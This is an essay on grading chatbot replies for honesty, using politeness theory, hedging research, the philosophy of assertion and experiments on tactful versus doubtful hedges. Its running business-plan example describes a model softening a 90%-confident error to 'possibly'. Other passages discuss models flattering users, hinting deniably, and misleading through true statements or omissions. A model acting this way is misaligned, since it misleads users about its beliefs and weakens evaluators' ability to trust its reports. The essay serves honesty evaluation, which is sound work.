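# Telling Politeness from Commitment When Evaluating Whether a Language Model Is Honest

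## What face-work, hedges and commitment are

In conversation, people look after one another's feelings and make claims that others can hold them to later. Linguists study the first as politeness and the second as commitment. Chatbots built on language models do both in nearly every reply, and anyone who grades those replies for honesty has to score the claims without letting politeness affect the score. This is difficult because phrases such as "possibly", "I think" and "you might want to" can soften a criticism, report a real doubt, or do both.

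Suppose a user shares a business plan and a model replies, "This is a thoughtful plan. You might want to look again at the revenue table, where some customers are possibly counted twice." When asked neutrally, the model is 90% confident of the double counting. Did it tell the user about the error, and did it do so as firmly as it believed it? One reader will say it did, since the reply identifies both the table and the problem. Another will object that "possibly" is too weak a word for 90% confidence. Both have a point, and judging how far each is right requires a vocabulary that sociologists and linguists developed from the 1950s onwards.

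### Face and face-work

The sociologist Erving Goffman defined face in his 1955 essay "On Face-Work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967). He observed that anyone who enters an encounter ends up taking a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that expresses a view of the situation and of the people in it. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. In other words, it is the self-image a person wants others to respect. For example, someone who hands over a business plan takes the line of a competent planner, and a mistake in the revenue table is inconsistent with that line.

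Face-work is whatever people do to keep their actions consistent with face. Some of it is defensive. A speaker may heavily qualify claims about himself, or make them half in jest, so that later failure will not discredit him. The rest protects other people, and Goffman's examples of it, from about seventy years ago, resemble the habits of chatbots. A considerate speaker leaves embarrassing facts unstated, adjusts his appraisals slightly, and explains in advance why nobody should take offence. He also gives deliberately vague replies, which keep other people's face intact "even if their welfare is not". The main worry about polite models is much the same, that they may protect users' face at the expense of their welfare.

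Goffman wrote about persons, so applying his account to software, which perhaps has no self-image to defend, goes a step beyond his essay. The step is small, though, because the face most at risk in the example is the user's. Goffman also placed face in the flow of events in an encounter, not inside anyone's head or body, and he counted mediated contact as well as face-to-face contact. He held that people take a line whether or not they mean to, because others will read one into what they do.

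Goffman compared studying face-saving to studying traffic rules, because both reveal the code a person follows but not where the person is going. In ordinary talk, people accept each other's lines provisionally and will voice agreement with judgments they do not share. A kind sentence such as "This is a thoughtful plan" is therefore weak evidence of what its speaker thinks, since it might be a considered judgment or just politeness.

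### Five ways to deliver one criticism

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed Goffman's idea into a theory of how people word what they say. *Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978) compared polite speech in English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) reissued the essay with a new introduction. Brown and Levinson divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. An utterance that puts either at risk is a face-threatening act. Criticism threatens positive face and advice threatens negative face, so the model's second sentence threatens both by finding a fault and proposing some work.

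A speaker who has to perform a face-threatening act has five options. Dimitrova-Galaczi's survey, *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates them with someone who wants the dishes washed, from the bare command "Wash the dishes" to wondering aloud whether any clean dishes are left. The table below illustrates the options with the business plan, from most to least threatening.

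| Strategy | What the speaker does | The criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | Makes the point with no softening | "The revenue table counts some customers twice." |
| On record, with positive politeness | Makes the point and shows approval or solidarity | "You've built a strong plan here. Let's fix the revenue table, which counts some customers twice." |
| On record, with negative politeness | Makes the point and plays down the imposition | "Sorry to be fussy, but could you look at the revenue table again? It counts some customers twice." |
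| Off record | Hints | "Customers with two subscriptions can make a revenue table tricky." |
| No face-threatening act | Says nothing of the problem | "This is a thoughtful plan." |

Positive politeness ranks as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel.

The threat to face falls with each row of the table, but the speaker's commitment stays the same through the first three. In each of those, the speaker has said that some customers are counted twice, and is wrong if they are not. In the fourth row the speaker only hints at this with a comment about subscriptions, and can always say that it was a general remark. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a teaching sheet based on the 1987 book, explains that when someone goes off record, "the actor cannot be held to a particular intent". A model can therefore be much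 gentler than the bald version without being less honest, as long as it stays on record.

The reply in the example opens with positive politeness and moves to negative politeness with "you might want to". It stays on record because it names both the table and the fault. The table of invented lines doesn't show how to classify "possibly", because none of those lines contains it. Brown and Levinson counted hedges among the ordinary tools of negative politeness, so "possibly" may be another courtesy, but it may also express doubt.

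How much softening should one expect? Brown and Levinson proposed that three quantities add up to the weight of a face-threatening act:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. The greater the sum, the more polite the strategy a speaker will choose. Goffman illustrates P in a footnote that quotes a British civil servant's cynical doctrine that nobody need regard the feelings of a junior clerk who has to go, while those of a Permanent Secretary are "a principal element in the situation". The values of these variables are less obvious for a chatbot, which is a stranger to most of its users and whose makers train it to serve them.

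The formula does not include the speaker's confidence. Suppose two reviewers of the same plan have the same relation to its author, but one is 90% sure of the double counting and the other is 40% sure. The formula assigns them the same amount of softening. An evaluator therefore can't use the amount of softening in a reply to measure the model's doubt.

### Whether the theory holds across cultures

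Other scholars have most often attacked Brown and Levinson's claim to have found principles common to all people. The main objection, as Dimitrova-Galaczi sets it out, is that the theory treats politeness as a strategy an individual picks to manage a threat to face, when in many societies it is largely a matter of acknowledging one's place. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto gives the example of "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face. To say it in Japanese, a speaker still has to choose among forms such as *da*, *desu* and *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relation to the listener. Sachiko Ide and other researchers call this discernment, and contrast it with the "volitional" politeness of Brown and Levinson's model. Work on Chinese likewise stresses norms over individual strategy, and Nwoye's studies of Igbo, a language of Nigeria, describe a face that belongs to the group.

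The usual reply is that both kinds of politeness exist everywhere, in different proportions. Every language has some forms that mark social standing, such as English terms of address, and languages differ in how far they make those forms obligatory. On this view, discernment and volition are two ends of one scale, running from less to more freedom in choosing words. O'Driscoll (2007), in *Brown and Levinson's face*, defends the model more selectively, arguing that positive and negative face are particularly useful for understanding talk across cultures and apply to more kinds of move than the original model allowed. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, similarly describes a shift towards studying politeness as something people negotiate within a particular interaction and culture.

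The reply defends the two wants better than it defends the ranking of strategies or the sum. The practical consequences for evaluators are fairly narrow. They should not apply a scheme tuned on English replies unchanged to Japanese ones, where an obligatory polite ending carries no information about doubt. Two users may also read the same English reply differently. Goffman noted that Western travellers used to complain that Chinese speakers told them only what they wanted to hear, while the Chinese complained that the travellers were boorish. He attributed both complaints to different ritual standards.

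### Hedges

The word "hedge" entered linguistics through George Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973), a paper on logic with little about manners. Lakoff started from the observation that many ordinary sentences are true to a degree. A robin is clearly a bird, a penguin less clearly so, and a bat hardly at all. He used the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets, in which membership in a category can take any value from 0 to 1. On his rough curve for American men of the time, someone of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and someone of 5 feet 11 inches to degree 0.8. The value of "not tall" is 1 minus the value of "tall", and the value of "tall and rich" is the lower of the values of "tall" and "rich".

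Lakoff describes hedges as words used "to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Some change the curve that shows how far each thing belongs to a category. "Very" shifts it so that fewer people qualify. "Sort of" raises the values of middling cases and lowers those of the clearest cases to zero, which is why "a chicken is sort of a bird" sounds about right and "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds false. Other hedges select among the criteria for belonging to a category. "Technically" requires only that something meet the definition, and it implies that something else important is missing. If a model had written "technically, the revenue table adds up", an attentive reader would have learned that something was wrong with the table.

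In all of these cases the hedge changes the claim itself, whereas "I think" and "possibly" weaken the speaker's commitment to it. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) drew this distinction in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of doctors talking to each other in a large pediatric intensive-care unit, where much of the uncertainty was about the medicine itself. *Hedging*, a survey of the concept on the website of the European University Viadrina in Germany, gives their two examples. "His feet were sort of blue" is vague about the colour, while "I think his feet were blue" is definite about the colour but less committed to the statement. Prince and colleagues called hedges like "sort of" approximators and hedges like "I think" shields. The more descriptive names are propositional hedges for approximators and relational hedges for shields.

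The distinction matters to an evaluator because the two kinds of hedge are checked against different facts. An evaluator can check "The table counts about forty customers twice" against the spreadsheet. The sentence is accurate if the number is 38 and false if it is 400. "I think the table counts forty customers twice" gives an exact number, which can also be checked against the spreadsheet, but to judge whether "I think" belonged there, the evaluator has to know how sure the speaker was.

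Not everyone accepts the division. The linguist John Skelton objected in 1988 that it is "sustainable only in the abstract", and the Viadrina survey agrees, because both kinds of hedge serve to make a sentence more acceptable to the hearer. The objection has some merit. "The revenue table is a bit off" has the form of a propositional hedge, but a tactful reviewer might say it of a table that is badly wrong. The survey also holds that words become hedges only in context, so nobody can write a complete list of them. The objection shows that the form of a hedge does not reveal the motive for it, but the division does not depend on motive. It separates claims to check against the world from reservations to check against the speaker, and evaluators need that separation even when a particular phrase is hard to place.

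Ken Hyland's *Writing without conviction?* (1996) examines why scientists hedge, using 26 research articles in molecular biology. Hyland found that hedges let writers state claims precisely and cautiously, and also show deference to colleagues who may disagree. He distinguishes hedges that fit a claim to its evidence, hedges that leave the reader room to judge, and hedges that protect the writer. Hedges of the last kind, such as "the data indicate", put some distance between authors and a claim that may turn out wrong. Hyland stresses that one hedge can serve several of these purposes at once.

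The scheme allows three readings of "possibly" in the business plan. As an accuracy hedge, it understates a 90% confidence by a wide margin. As a courtesy to the reader, it reports no level of confidence. It may also protect the writer in case the table turns out to be right. There is independent evidence that people commonly hedge out of courtesy. The Viadrina survey cites a 1990 study in which Janet Holmes found that women often used hedges to signal solidarity with the listener rather than uncertainty. Psychologists have run experiments on whether listeners can tell a courteous hedge from a doubtful one.

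### Commitment, honesty and accuracy

Commitment is what others can fairly hold a speaker to, and how strongly, given what the speaker said. It has a content (that the table counts some customers twice) and a strength (certainly, probably, perhaps). One way to find both is to imagine what the user could fairly complain about later. If the user leaves the table alone and an investor finds the double counting, the user has no complaint against the model after the bald version, but a good one after the hint about subscriptions or after silence. After the actual reply the user has perhaps a weaker complaint, because the model mentioned the problem but made it sound minor. If the table was right all along, the user can fault the model for an error after the bald version, less so after the actual reply, and not at all after the hint. Philosophers disagree about what exactly a hedged sentence asserts,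 but this rough notion of fair complaint is enough to start with.

A reply is honest if it says what the model believes, and accurate if what it says is true. If a model says flatly that a table counts some customers twice, and believes it, but is mistaken because two different customers share a name, its reply is honest but inaccurate. If the model believes the table is fine but invents a fault to look thorough, and the fault happens to be there, its reply is accurate but dishonest. A grader who judges honesty from the spreadsheet alone will get both cases wrong. Accuracy is scored by comparing the reply with the world, and honesty by comparing it with what the model believes and how strongly. A reply that makes 90% confidence sound like 30% misrepresents the strength of the model's belief, which is a failure of honesty even if every word is true.

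This requires that a model hold something. Evaluators don't need to settle whether models have beliefs as people do, because a simpler definition is enough. A model holds that the table counts some customers twice if it consistently gives that answer to neutral questions, which don't reveal who wrote the plan or which answer the asker hopes for. An evaluator might give the model the table in three fresh conversations, asking in one whether any customer appears more than once, in another whether each customer appears exactly once, and in the third for a general check with no hint of the problem. If the model reports the double counting every time, it holds that the table double counts customers. Similarly, the 90% in the example is a confidence that stays about the same however the question is worded. If the answers change with the wording, the model holds nothing on the matter, and a firm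 reply either way would misrepresent the model.

The weakness of the thin notion is that stability shows only that the answer does not depend on what the evaluator varied. A model whose training has made it encouraging about every business plan may also be encouraging when asked neutrally, and the evaluator will then record politeness as the model's opinion.

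## Deciding what a reply asserts

Before comparing a reply with what the model holds to be true, an evaluator lists the reply's claims and notes how strongly the model committed to each. "Paris is the capital of France" contains one claim. The reply about the business plan is harder because its first sentence is praise, and its second puts a claim about double counting inside advice and softens it with "possibly".

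### What a hedge does to an assertion

In "Jane left the party, I think", the words "I think" are a relational hedge, and philosophers call the whole sentence a hedged assertion. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk separate an assertion's content (the proposition) from its force (the way the speaker commits to it), and they study hedges that affect the force. Some qualifiers don't affect the force. "Frankly, Jane left the party" commits the speaker as fully as the plain sentence does, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a model's "frankly" or "to be direct" as a hedge.

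Hedged assertions raise three questions: what commitment an assertion carries without the hedge, how the hedge weakens that commitment, and whether the result is still an assertion.

For the starting point, they favour the rule that a speaker must not assert something without knowing it, and they support it with sentences that sound right or wrong to English speakers. "Maybe Jane left the party, but I don't know" sounds fine. "Maybe Jane left the party, and I know this" sounds bizarre, because someone who knows has no need of "maybe". "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds like a contradiction, even though both halves could be true. All three judgments make sense if speakers present themselves as knowing what they state plainly, and hedge to avoid doing so.

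Some hedge may therefore have been right for the business plan. A one-in-ten chance of error is a lot for a speaker who claims to know, so a model with 90% confidence could reasonably avoid the flat statement "The revenue table counts some customers twice." But "possibly" is much weaker than "very likely", which would have fitted. Philosophers have proposed other standards for plain assertion, including belief and reasonable belief, and the flat statement would probably meet those. A sensible grader would accept either the flat statement or the one hedged with "very likely", whereas a grader who penalised every hedge would penalise an honest reply.

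Benton and van Elswyk propose that a hedge reduces responsibility because a speaker's responsibility depends on the position they present themselves as being in. If I present myself as thinking that Jane left, rather than knowing it, I am responsible only for thinking so and not for her having left. Competing theories define assertion as taking on a commitment, such as defending the claim with evidence if asked. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that these theories can explain hedging, because they attach a fixed amount of commitment to every assertion. The idea that speakers have a duty to defend what they say is still useful to an evaluator.

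The sharpest disagreement is over whether a hedged assertion is an assertion at all. The traditional view groups it instead with guessing, conjecturing and predicting, which present the speaker as falling short of knowledge. The strongest rival view comes from the philosopher McKinnon, who argued in the 2015 book *Norms of Assertion* that all of these are assertions and differ only in their degree of commitment. Under McKinnon's rule, a speaker may assert something if they have supporting reasons for it and the setting is suitable. This scheme is simpler, and Benton and van Elswyk admit that the traditional one may need as many kinds of speech act as there are degrees of confidence. But they object that if "perhaps Jane left" already asserts that Jane left, nobody can say what the speaker was hedging against.

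They leave the matter open, and an evaluator can too, while keeping records in McKinnon's way. If the evaluator lists only full assertions, "some customers are possibly counted twice" is left out, and a model could avoid being graded by hedging everything. If the evaluator includes hedged claims but treats them as unhedged, a careful model is marked wrong whenever a guess turns out to be false. Listing every claim with its strength avoids both problems.

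### The question the reply answers

A hedge such as "might" can weaken an answer or be part of what the answer asserts, depending on the question. Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* gives the example of the reply "The monstera might have wilted". If the question is "Which plant wilted?", the speaker is answering that the monstera wilted, and "might" weakens that answer. But if someone on holiday who forgot to arrange for watering asks "Might the monstera have wilted?", the same reply answers the question outright, because the question is about a possibility.

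His explanation, which he calls the positional theory, is that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows its content. A hedge such as "might", "probably" or "I think" replaces that signal if it indicates something weaker than knowledge and the part of the sentence that connects to the earlier conversation doesn't include it. When "The monstera might have wilted" answers "Which plant wilted?", the part that connects is "the monstera wilted", so "might" hedges it. When the same sentence answers "Might the monstera have wilted?", the whole sentence connects, so the default signal stays in place.

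An evaluator therefore needs the user's message as well as the reply to identify a model's claims. If the user had asked, "Could any customers be counted twice?", the reply "Some customers are possibly counted twice" would fully answer the question by claiming only that double counting is possible. That claim would be true, and the model could fairly be 90% confident in it, though a more helpful reply would also say how likely the error was. If the user had asked what was wrong with the table, the same sentence would be a weak claim that the table counts some customers twice.

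Van Elswyk also observes that several hedges can work as one. "I think the monstera might have" gives a single hedged answer, so counting hedges is a poor way to measure how weak a claim is. Another of van Elswyk's observations is that speakers can hedge by naming someone else as the source. "Theresa said that the monstera wilted" answers the question without stating the speaker's own view, and listeners usually take the speaker to be no surer than Theresa. A model does the same when it begins with "Based on the figures you provided". The phrase is harmless if the model has no opinion of the figures, but if it believes they are wrong, the phrase lets it pass on a false total without vouching for it.

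Most scholars of hedging have held the simpler view that hedges directly modify the force of a speech act. Van Elswyk objects that words like "might" and "probably" also appear inside questions and under other verbs, where they have no force to modify. On another approach, listeners infer the hedge because what they hear sounds odd. The linguist McCready applied this approach to sentences such as "I might be wrong about this, but the monstera wilted". Van Elswyk replies that neither he nor anyone he has consulted finds that sentence acceptable. This is surprising, since people and chatbots often write "I may be wrong, but". The evidence on all sides is thin, because these arguments rest on how invented sentences sound to a few speakers. The dependence on the question is the best supported part of van Elswyk's account, since it appears with verbs, adverbs, auxiliaries and adjectives, and most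 readers can check it by ear.

### Challenge, retraction and deniability

An evaluator can put this theory to work by imagining how a conversation would continue after the reply.

The challenge test uses two possible responses from the user. "That's false!" disputes the content of a claim, so asking what the user would be denying identifies that content. "How do you know?" questions the signal that the speaker knows, so it tests the claim's strength. Both are natural after "The revenue table counts some customers twice". After "I think the revenue table counts some customers twice", the user can still say "That's false!", but "How do you know?" sounds odd, and "Why do you think so?" is the natural question. A variant is to put "I don't know, but" in front of the model's sentence. If the result sounds normal, the sentence was hedged. The variant gives unclear results with "must". Van Elswyk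 hears "I don't know. But the monstera must have wilted" as a clash and takes "must" to be strong, while other linguists think it is weaker than a plain statement.

The retraction test measures a speaker's commitment by how much they would have to take back if the claim turned out to be wrong. It follows from the idea that asserting something means answering for it. A reviewer who flatly reported double counting would have to withdraw the claim. One who wrote "very likely" should also correct it, though with less embarrassment, and one who wrote "possibly" could reply that it was possible.

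Deniability is whether a speaker could credibly claim not to have said something. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, studied this in cases where being understood carries a risk. A driver who wants to bribe a police officer doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. An open offer succeeds with a corrupt officer and leads to arrest by an honest one. A remark that it might be best "to take care of the ticket here" can also succeed with a corrupt officer, and it is less risky because it gives an honest one little to act on.

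Brown and Levinson had treated such hints as the most polite way to make a request. Lee and Pinker tested this with an online questionnaire of 114 people. Each participant read about a new employee asking for help with an analysis, in eight versions that varied the hearer's power, the closeness of the two people and the size of the favour. Participants also read about a bribe, a threat and a sexual proposition, and rated how likely the speaker was to use each of five wordings, from blunt to very indirect. Making the favour more awkward to ask changed how polite participants expected the speaker to be, but did not make them expect more hinting. They expected more hinting in the scenarios where the speaker couldn't be sure how the hearer would take the request. The participants were judging fictional characters' requests rather than criticism, but the results support treating a hint as a different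 kind of act from a softened statement. If a reply only hints at a criticism, an evaluator should not record it as an especially polite criticism.

A hint can also be deniable even when everyone understands it. Lee and Pinker argue that people use transparent innuendo because it keeps a request from being openly acknowledged between them. An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether the user would understand a hint and whether the user could hold the model to it. An experienced founder might understand the hint about customers with two subscriptions, but no user could hold the model to it.

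Training could produce something like the driver's calculation in a language model, even though the model doesn't risk arrest. If raters reward replies they enjoy, hinting at criticism can please those who want it without annoying those who don't. This explanation is a conjecture, and the test doesn't depend on it.

### Phrases and silences that are hard to list

Ritual phrases appear in almost every transcript. "Happy to help" has the form of a claim about the model's feelings, but a user who replied "How do you know?" would have misunderstood it, and nobody would expect a retraction. It opens or closes a conversation, much as "Yours sincerely" closes a letter, so it can go on the list with no commitment beside it. "Great question" is less clear, since questions do differ in quality. One way to decide is to check whether the model says it about good and bad questions alike. If it does, regular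 users learn to ignore the phrase, though a new user may not have learned to yet. But when a student asks whether a question is good enough for a thesis, "Great question" answers them, and the model is honest only if it believes the question is good.

Praise is similar but usually asserts more. "This is a thoughtful plan" passes the challenge test, because the user could ask what makes the model say so and expect reasons. The model is still committed to the claim even if some listeners discount it as courtesy. The main difficulty is that "thoughtful" is vague enough to fit nearly any plan, so it is hard to show that the compliment is false. More specific praise, such as "Your cost estimates are realistic," is easier to check, and an error in it can matter to an investor.

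Advice differs from both. "You might want to look again at the revenue table" recommends an action, so "That's false!" is not a sensible reply. The "might" leaves the decision to the user rather than expressing doubt about what the user wants. But the advice would be pointless without a reason to look, and the user can ask "Why?" An evaluator should list the recommendation and then look for the claim that supports it, in the same sentence or elsewhere. If there is none, the model has recommended an action without committing itself to anything being wrong.

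Models also take on claims when they build on what users tell them. Suppose the user writes, "We have 2,000 paying customers. How should we present that to investors?" and the model drafts a slide with 2,000 on it. The model hasn't said that the number is right, and if challenged it could point out that the number came from the user. But its advice depends on the number being right, and if the model believes the true figure is 1,600, it has helped to spread an error. The list should show such a premise as accepted, with the user as its source. Developers treat this as a separate problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include an August change to the company's rules that clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Later work on benchmarks measures how often models let such premises pass.

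The most troublesome replies are misleading but contain nothing false. A model that has found the double counting could write, "The totals in your revenue table add up correctly." That might be true, since the sums can be right even when the rows are wrong. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is trying to be informative and relevant, and fill in whatever that assumption requires. The user will therefore conclude that the table is fine. They can't call the reply itself false, because only their inference is false, and the model can deny having said it.

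Leaving the table out can have the same effect. An evaluator can't list everything a reply omits, so the user's request again determines which omissions count. If the user asked "What should I fix before I show this to investors?", a reply that doesn't mention the revenue table implies that the model found nothing serious there. The same omission implies much less if the request was "Please correct my spelling". For both misleading truths and omissions, the entry should state the implied claim, mark it as implied, and note the question that made the inference reasonable. Otherwise a model could get a perfect honesty score while misleading users with carefully chosen true statements.

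### White lies and the developers' standards

Claiming to love a disappointing present is a white lie, and plenty of people would call it good manners. Developers have had to decide whether their models may tell such lies. Anthropic addresses the question in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses in training its Claude models. The company describes the document as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, but warns in the preface that the model's behaviour might not always match it.

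Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution's passage on white lies. Anthropic wants Claude's honesty to be "substantially higher" than many accounts of human ethics require, so Claude should not tell even a white lie such as claiming to like a gift it dislikes. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. The post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces a passage saying that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Under that passage, giving deliberately vague answers to placate people also violates the standard.

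A reply can still be tactful, because honesty limits what it commits to but leaves the register open. In a case about a grieving person, Anthropic lets Claude choose what to emphasise and how to put it kindly, as long as it doesn't deceive. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026) that telling someone something hard to hear, without harshness, is a way of caring for them.

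OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency and another of which is care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

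Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He observes that the Spec's five values often conflict, so the document is largely about trade-offs. White lies are one such conflict, because social norms often favour them even though they are dishonest. Anthropic has settled this conflict in advance with its example of the gift, but under OpenAI's five values somebody still has to weigh honesty against the norm.

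Both standards would count against "possibly" in the business-plan reply, but they require different evidence. Under OpenAI's definition of honesty, an evaluator need only show that the word misreports how uncertain the model is. Anthropic's passage on vagueness concerns motive, so the evaluator would need some sign that the model chose the weak word to placate the user. One such sign would be that the model writes "very likely" when it doesn't know that the user wrote the plan.

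OpenAI's and Anthropic's standards would differ more clearly if a user gave a standing instruction such as "Whatever you think of my drafts, tell me they're good," and weeks later the model called a careless plan thoughtful. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override the parts of the Spec that OpenAI places at user level, so the praise would be permitted if the rule against flattery sits at that level. Under Anthropic's near-absolute standard, the praise looks like a white lie, especially if the user has forgotten the instruction and believes the compliment. The difference is smaller when the request is recent. Someone who asks for a pep talk and gets one a moment later has hardly been deceived, and both companies could reasonably allow it.

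An evaluator who grades models from several developers needs to choose one standard and state it. Scoring each model against its own developer's rules would instead measure whether the model does what its developer promised.

### The business-plan reply as a list

The user in the running example shared a plan without asking anything specific, so the evaluator has to supply the question. A fair guess is "What do you think of this, and what should I change?" The reply then gives three entries.

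| Claim or act | Challenge | Retraction | Deniability | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: the plan is thoughtful | "What makes you say so?" fits | The model must withdraw it if the plan is careless | Low, though "thoughtful" is vague | Full |
| Advice: look at the revenue table again | "Why?" fits, "That's false!" does not | The model withdraws the advice if the table is fine | Low, though the model can say it was optional | A mild recommendation |
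| Error claim: the table counts some customers twice | "That's false!" fits, "How do you know?" is odd | The model should correct itself, but can point to "possibly" | Low for raising the problem, high for having called it real | Weak |

The praise is the strongest commitment in the reply because it has no hedge, though most readers would skip it. The example doesn't show what the model thinks of the plan as a whole, so the evaluator has to ask neutral questions about that too. The praise is honest if the model consistently calls the plan well thought out, but it is a white lie of the kind Anthropic rules out if the model calls the plan careless.

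The advice is sound at any reasonable level of confidence, since even a 40% chance of double counting would justify another look at a table meant for investors. Saying "you might want to" doesn't make the model less honest, but it could be too mild for the stakes. That would be a fault in the advice, to be judged by what would happen if the user ignored it.

The error claim is the difficult one, and van Elswyk's theory shows why readers disagree about it. The clause "where some customers are possibly counted twice" gives a reason for the advice. A possibility is enough for that, so "possibly" can be read as part of a plain and true statement that an error is possible. The clause also answers the user's unspoken question about what needs changing, and as an answer it is a hedged claim that the error exists. Van Elswyk describes a similar case, in which "possible" hedges a sentence in relation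 to an earlier question but not as a conclusion from another remark. A defender of the reply will prefer to read the clause as only a reason to check.

The evaluator should list the hedged claim, because the user mainly wants to know whether the table is wrong. On that reading, the model did tell the user about the problem, but it committed only weakly to a claim it holds with 90% confidence. The entry is the same whether the model hedged out of courtesy or doubt, because it records only what the user could hold the model to.

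## Telling a tactful hedge from a doubtful one

An evaluator can record "possibly" as a weak commitment without knowing why the model used it, but the reason affects what the user learns. A user who reads the word as doubt will treat the double counting as an open question, while one who reads it as tact will suspect that the error is real. Psychologists have studied how people choose between these readings, using hypothetical scenarios about doctors, friends and critics of amateur poetry. They know more about listeners than about speakers, and the evidence on the two only partly agrees.

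### Possible deafness and possible insomnia

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and telling them the same about deafness. About 4% of the French population developed each condition in a year, so the two were equally likely. Earlier experiments had found that listeners take the same word to mean a higher probability when the illness is worse, which psychologists call the severity bias. The existing explanation was that worry draws people's attention to high probabilities. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that politeness was the cause.

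For each illness, participants saw ten probabilities from 10% to 100% and rated how well each one matched what the doctor thought. The ratings form a curve like Lakoff's curve for "tall", which peaks at the probability that fits "possibly" best. Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully. For insomnia, 17.4% chose tact, compared with 60% for deafness.

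| Announcement | Peak when read as doubt | Peak when read as tact | Peak for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" insomnia | .57 (669 people) | .71 (141 people) | .59 |
| "Possibly" deafness | .55 (324 people) | .74 (486 people) | .67 |

The illness makes little difference within either reading. "Possibly" means about 56% to people who hear doubt and a little over 70% to people who hear tact, and the severity of the illness mostly affects which of these readings they adopt. Averaging the two readings, weighted by the number of people who chose each, almost reproduces the overall results:

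Insomnia: (669 × .57 + 141 × .71) / 810 = .59

Deafness: (324 × .55 + 486 × .74) / 810 = .66

The reported figure for deafness is .67, and rounding can explain the difference. If only 17.4% of participants had thought the speaker was being tactful in announcing deafness, the same calculation would give .58, and there would be no severity bias.

The best evidence against the worry explanation comes from the 295 participants who heard doubt both times. They presumably found deafness as alarming as everyone else did, but their peaks were .57 for insomnia and .56 for deafness. Another 374 heard doubt about insomnia and tact about deafness, and only 29 did the reverse.

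The design has a weakness, which is that participants gave their probabilities before they explained the doctor's motive. Some may have felt that deafness sounded likely and then picked tact as the reason. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, had avoided this problem by leaving motives out. They gave 112 students in Leeds some neutral statements, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and some criticisms and impositions, such as "You have made a big mistake". Each statement contained either "possibly" or "probably". The peak for "possibly" rose from .58 in neutral statements to .70 in face-threatening ones, and the peak for "probably" rose from .67 to .80. (All the face-threatening sentences began with "you" or "your" and none of the neutral ones did, which may have contributed.)

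Listeners corrected only partly for politeness, though the researchers had expected estimates for a polite hedge to peak close to certainty, as if listeners ignored the word. In the business plan, the model is 90% confident that some customers are counted twice. A user who takes "possibly" as doubt will put the chance at about 56%, and a user who takes it as tact will put it at 70% or a little more. Both figures are too low, so an evaluator can call the word too weak without settling why the model used it. If the model were 70% confident, the motive would matter much more, because users who took the word as tact would get about the right number and users who took it as doubt would still guess too low.

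These figures are rough guides because they come from French adults imagining a doctor and British students imagining an acquaintance, and individual answers varied widely around the averages.

### What tactful speakers say

Listeners may misjudge why a speaker hedges, but a count by Youmans (2001), cited by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, suggests they have good reason to suspect tact. Youmans found 787 probability terms per 20,000 words of American English, about one every 25 words, and judged that 39% of them served to manage face rather than to report likelihood. That percentage depends on an analyst's reading of each speaker's motive, which is hard to establish.

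In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) recruited 132 Americans online and gave each two pieces of bad news to deliver to a friend. In one scenario, the friend has just bought a used car that the participant thinks has a 50% probability of breaking down within months. In the other, the friend has put all his savings into shares that have a 50% probability of losing their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle. Afterwards, they said whether they had wanted to communicate the probability they had in mind, to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong.

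Tact and caution together made up 41.6% of the stated intentions. The table below combines the two scenarios and leaves out 18 answers in which participants described an intention in their own words instead of choosing one of the three options.

| Stated intention | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform (136 answers) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
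| To be tactful (69 answers) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious (41 answers) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

About a third of each group overstated the risk. Many tactful and cautious speakers understated it, while informative speakers mostly reported it accurately. A few people overstated it on purpose, explaining that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Averages hide this pattern. Sirota and Juanchich also asked participants what percentage each phrase meant to them. By that measure, informative speakers conveyed a risk of about 57% on average, tactful speakers about 50% and cautious speakers about 45%. The true risk was 50%, so the average for tactful speakers was almost exactly right, although fewer than a third of them had chosen the accurate phrase. An evaluator who checked only whether a model's hedges were right on average could miss the same problem.

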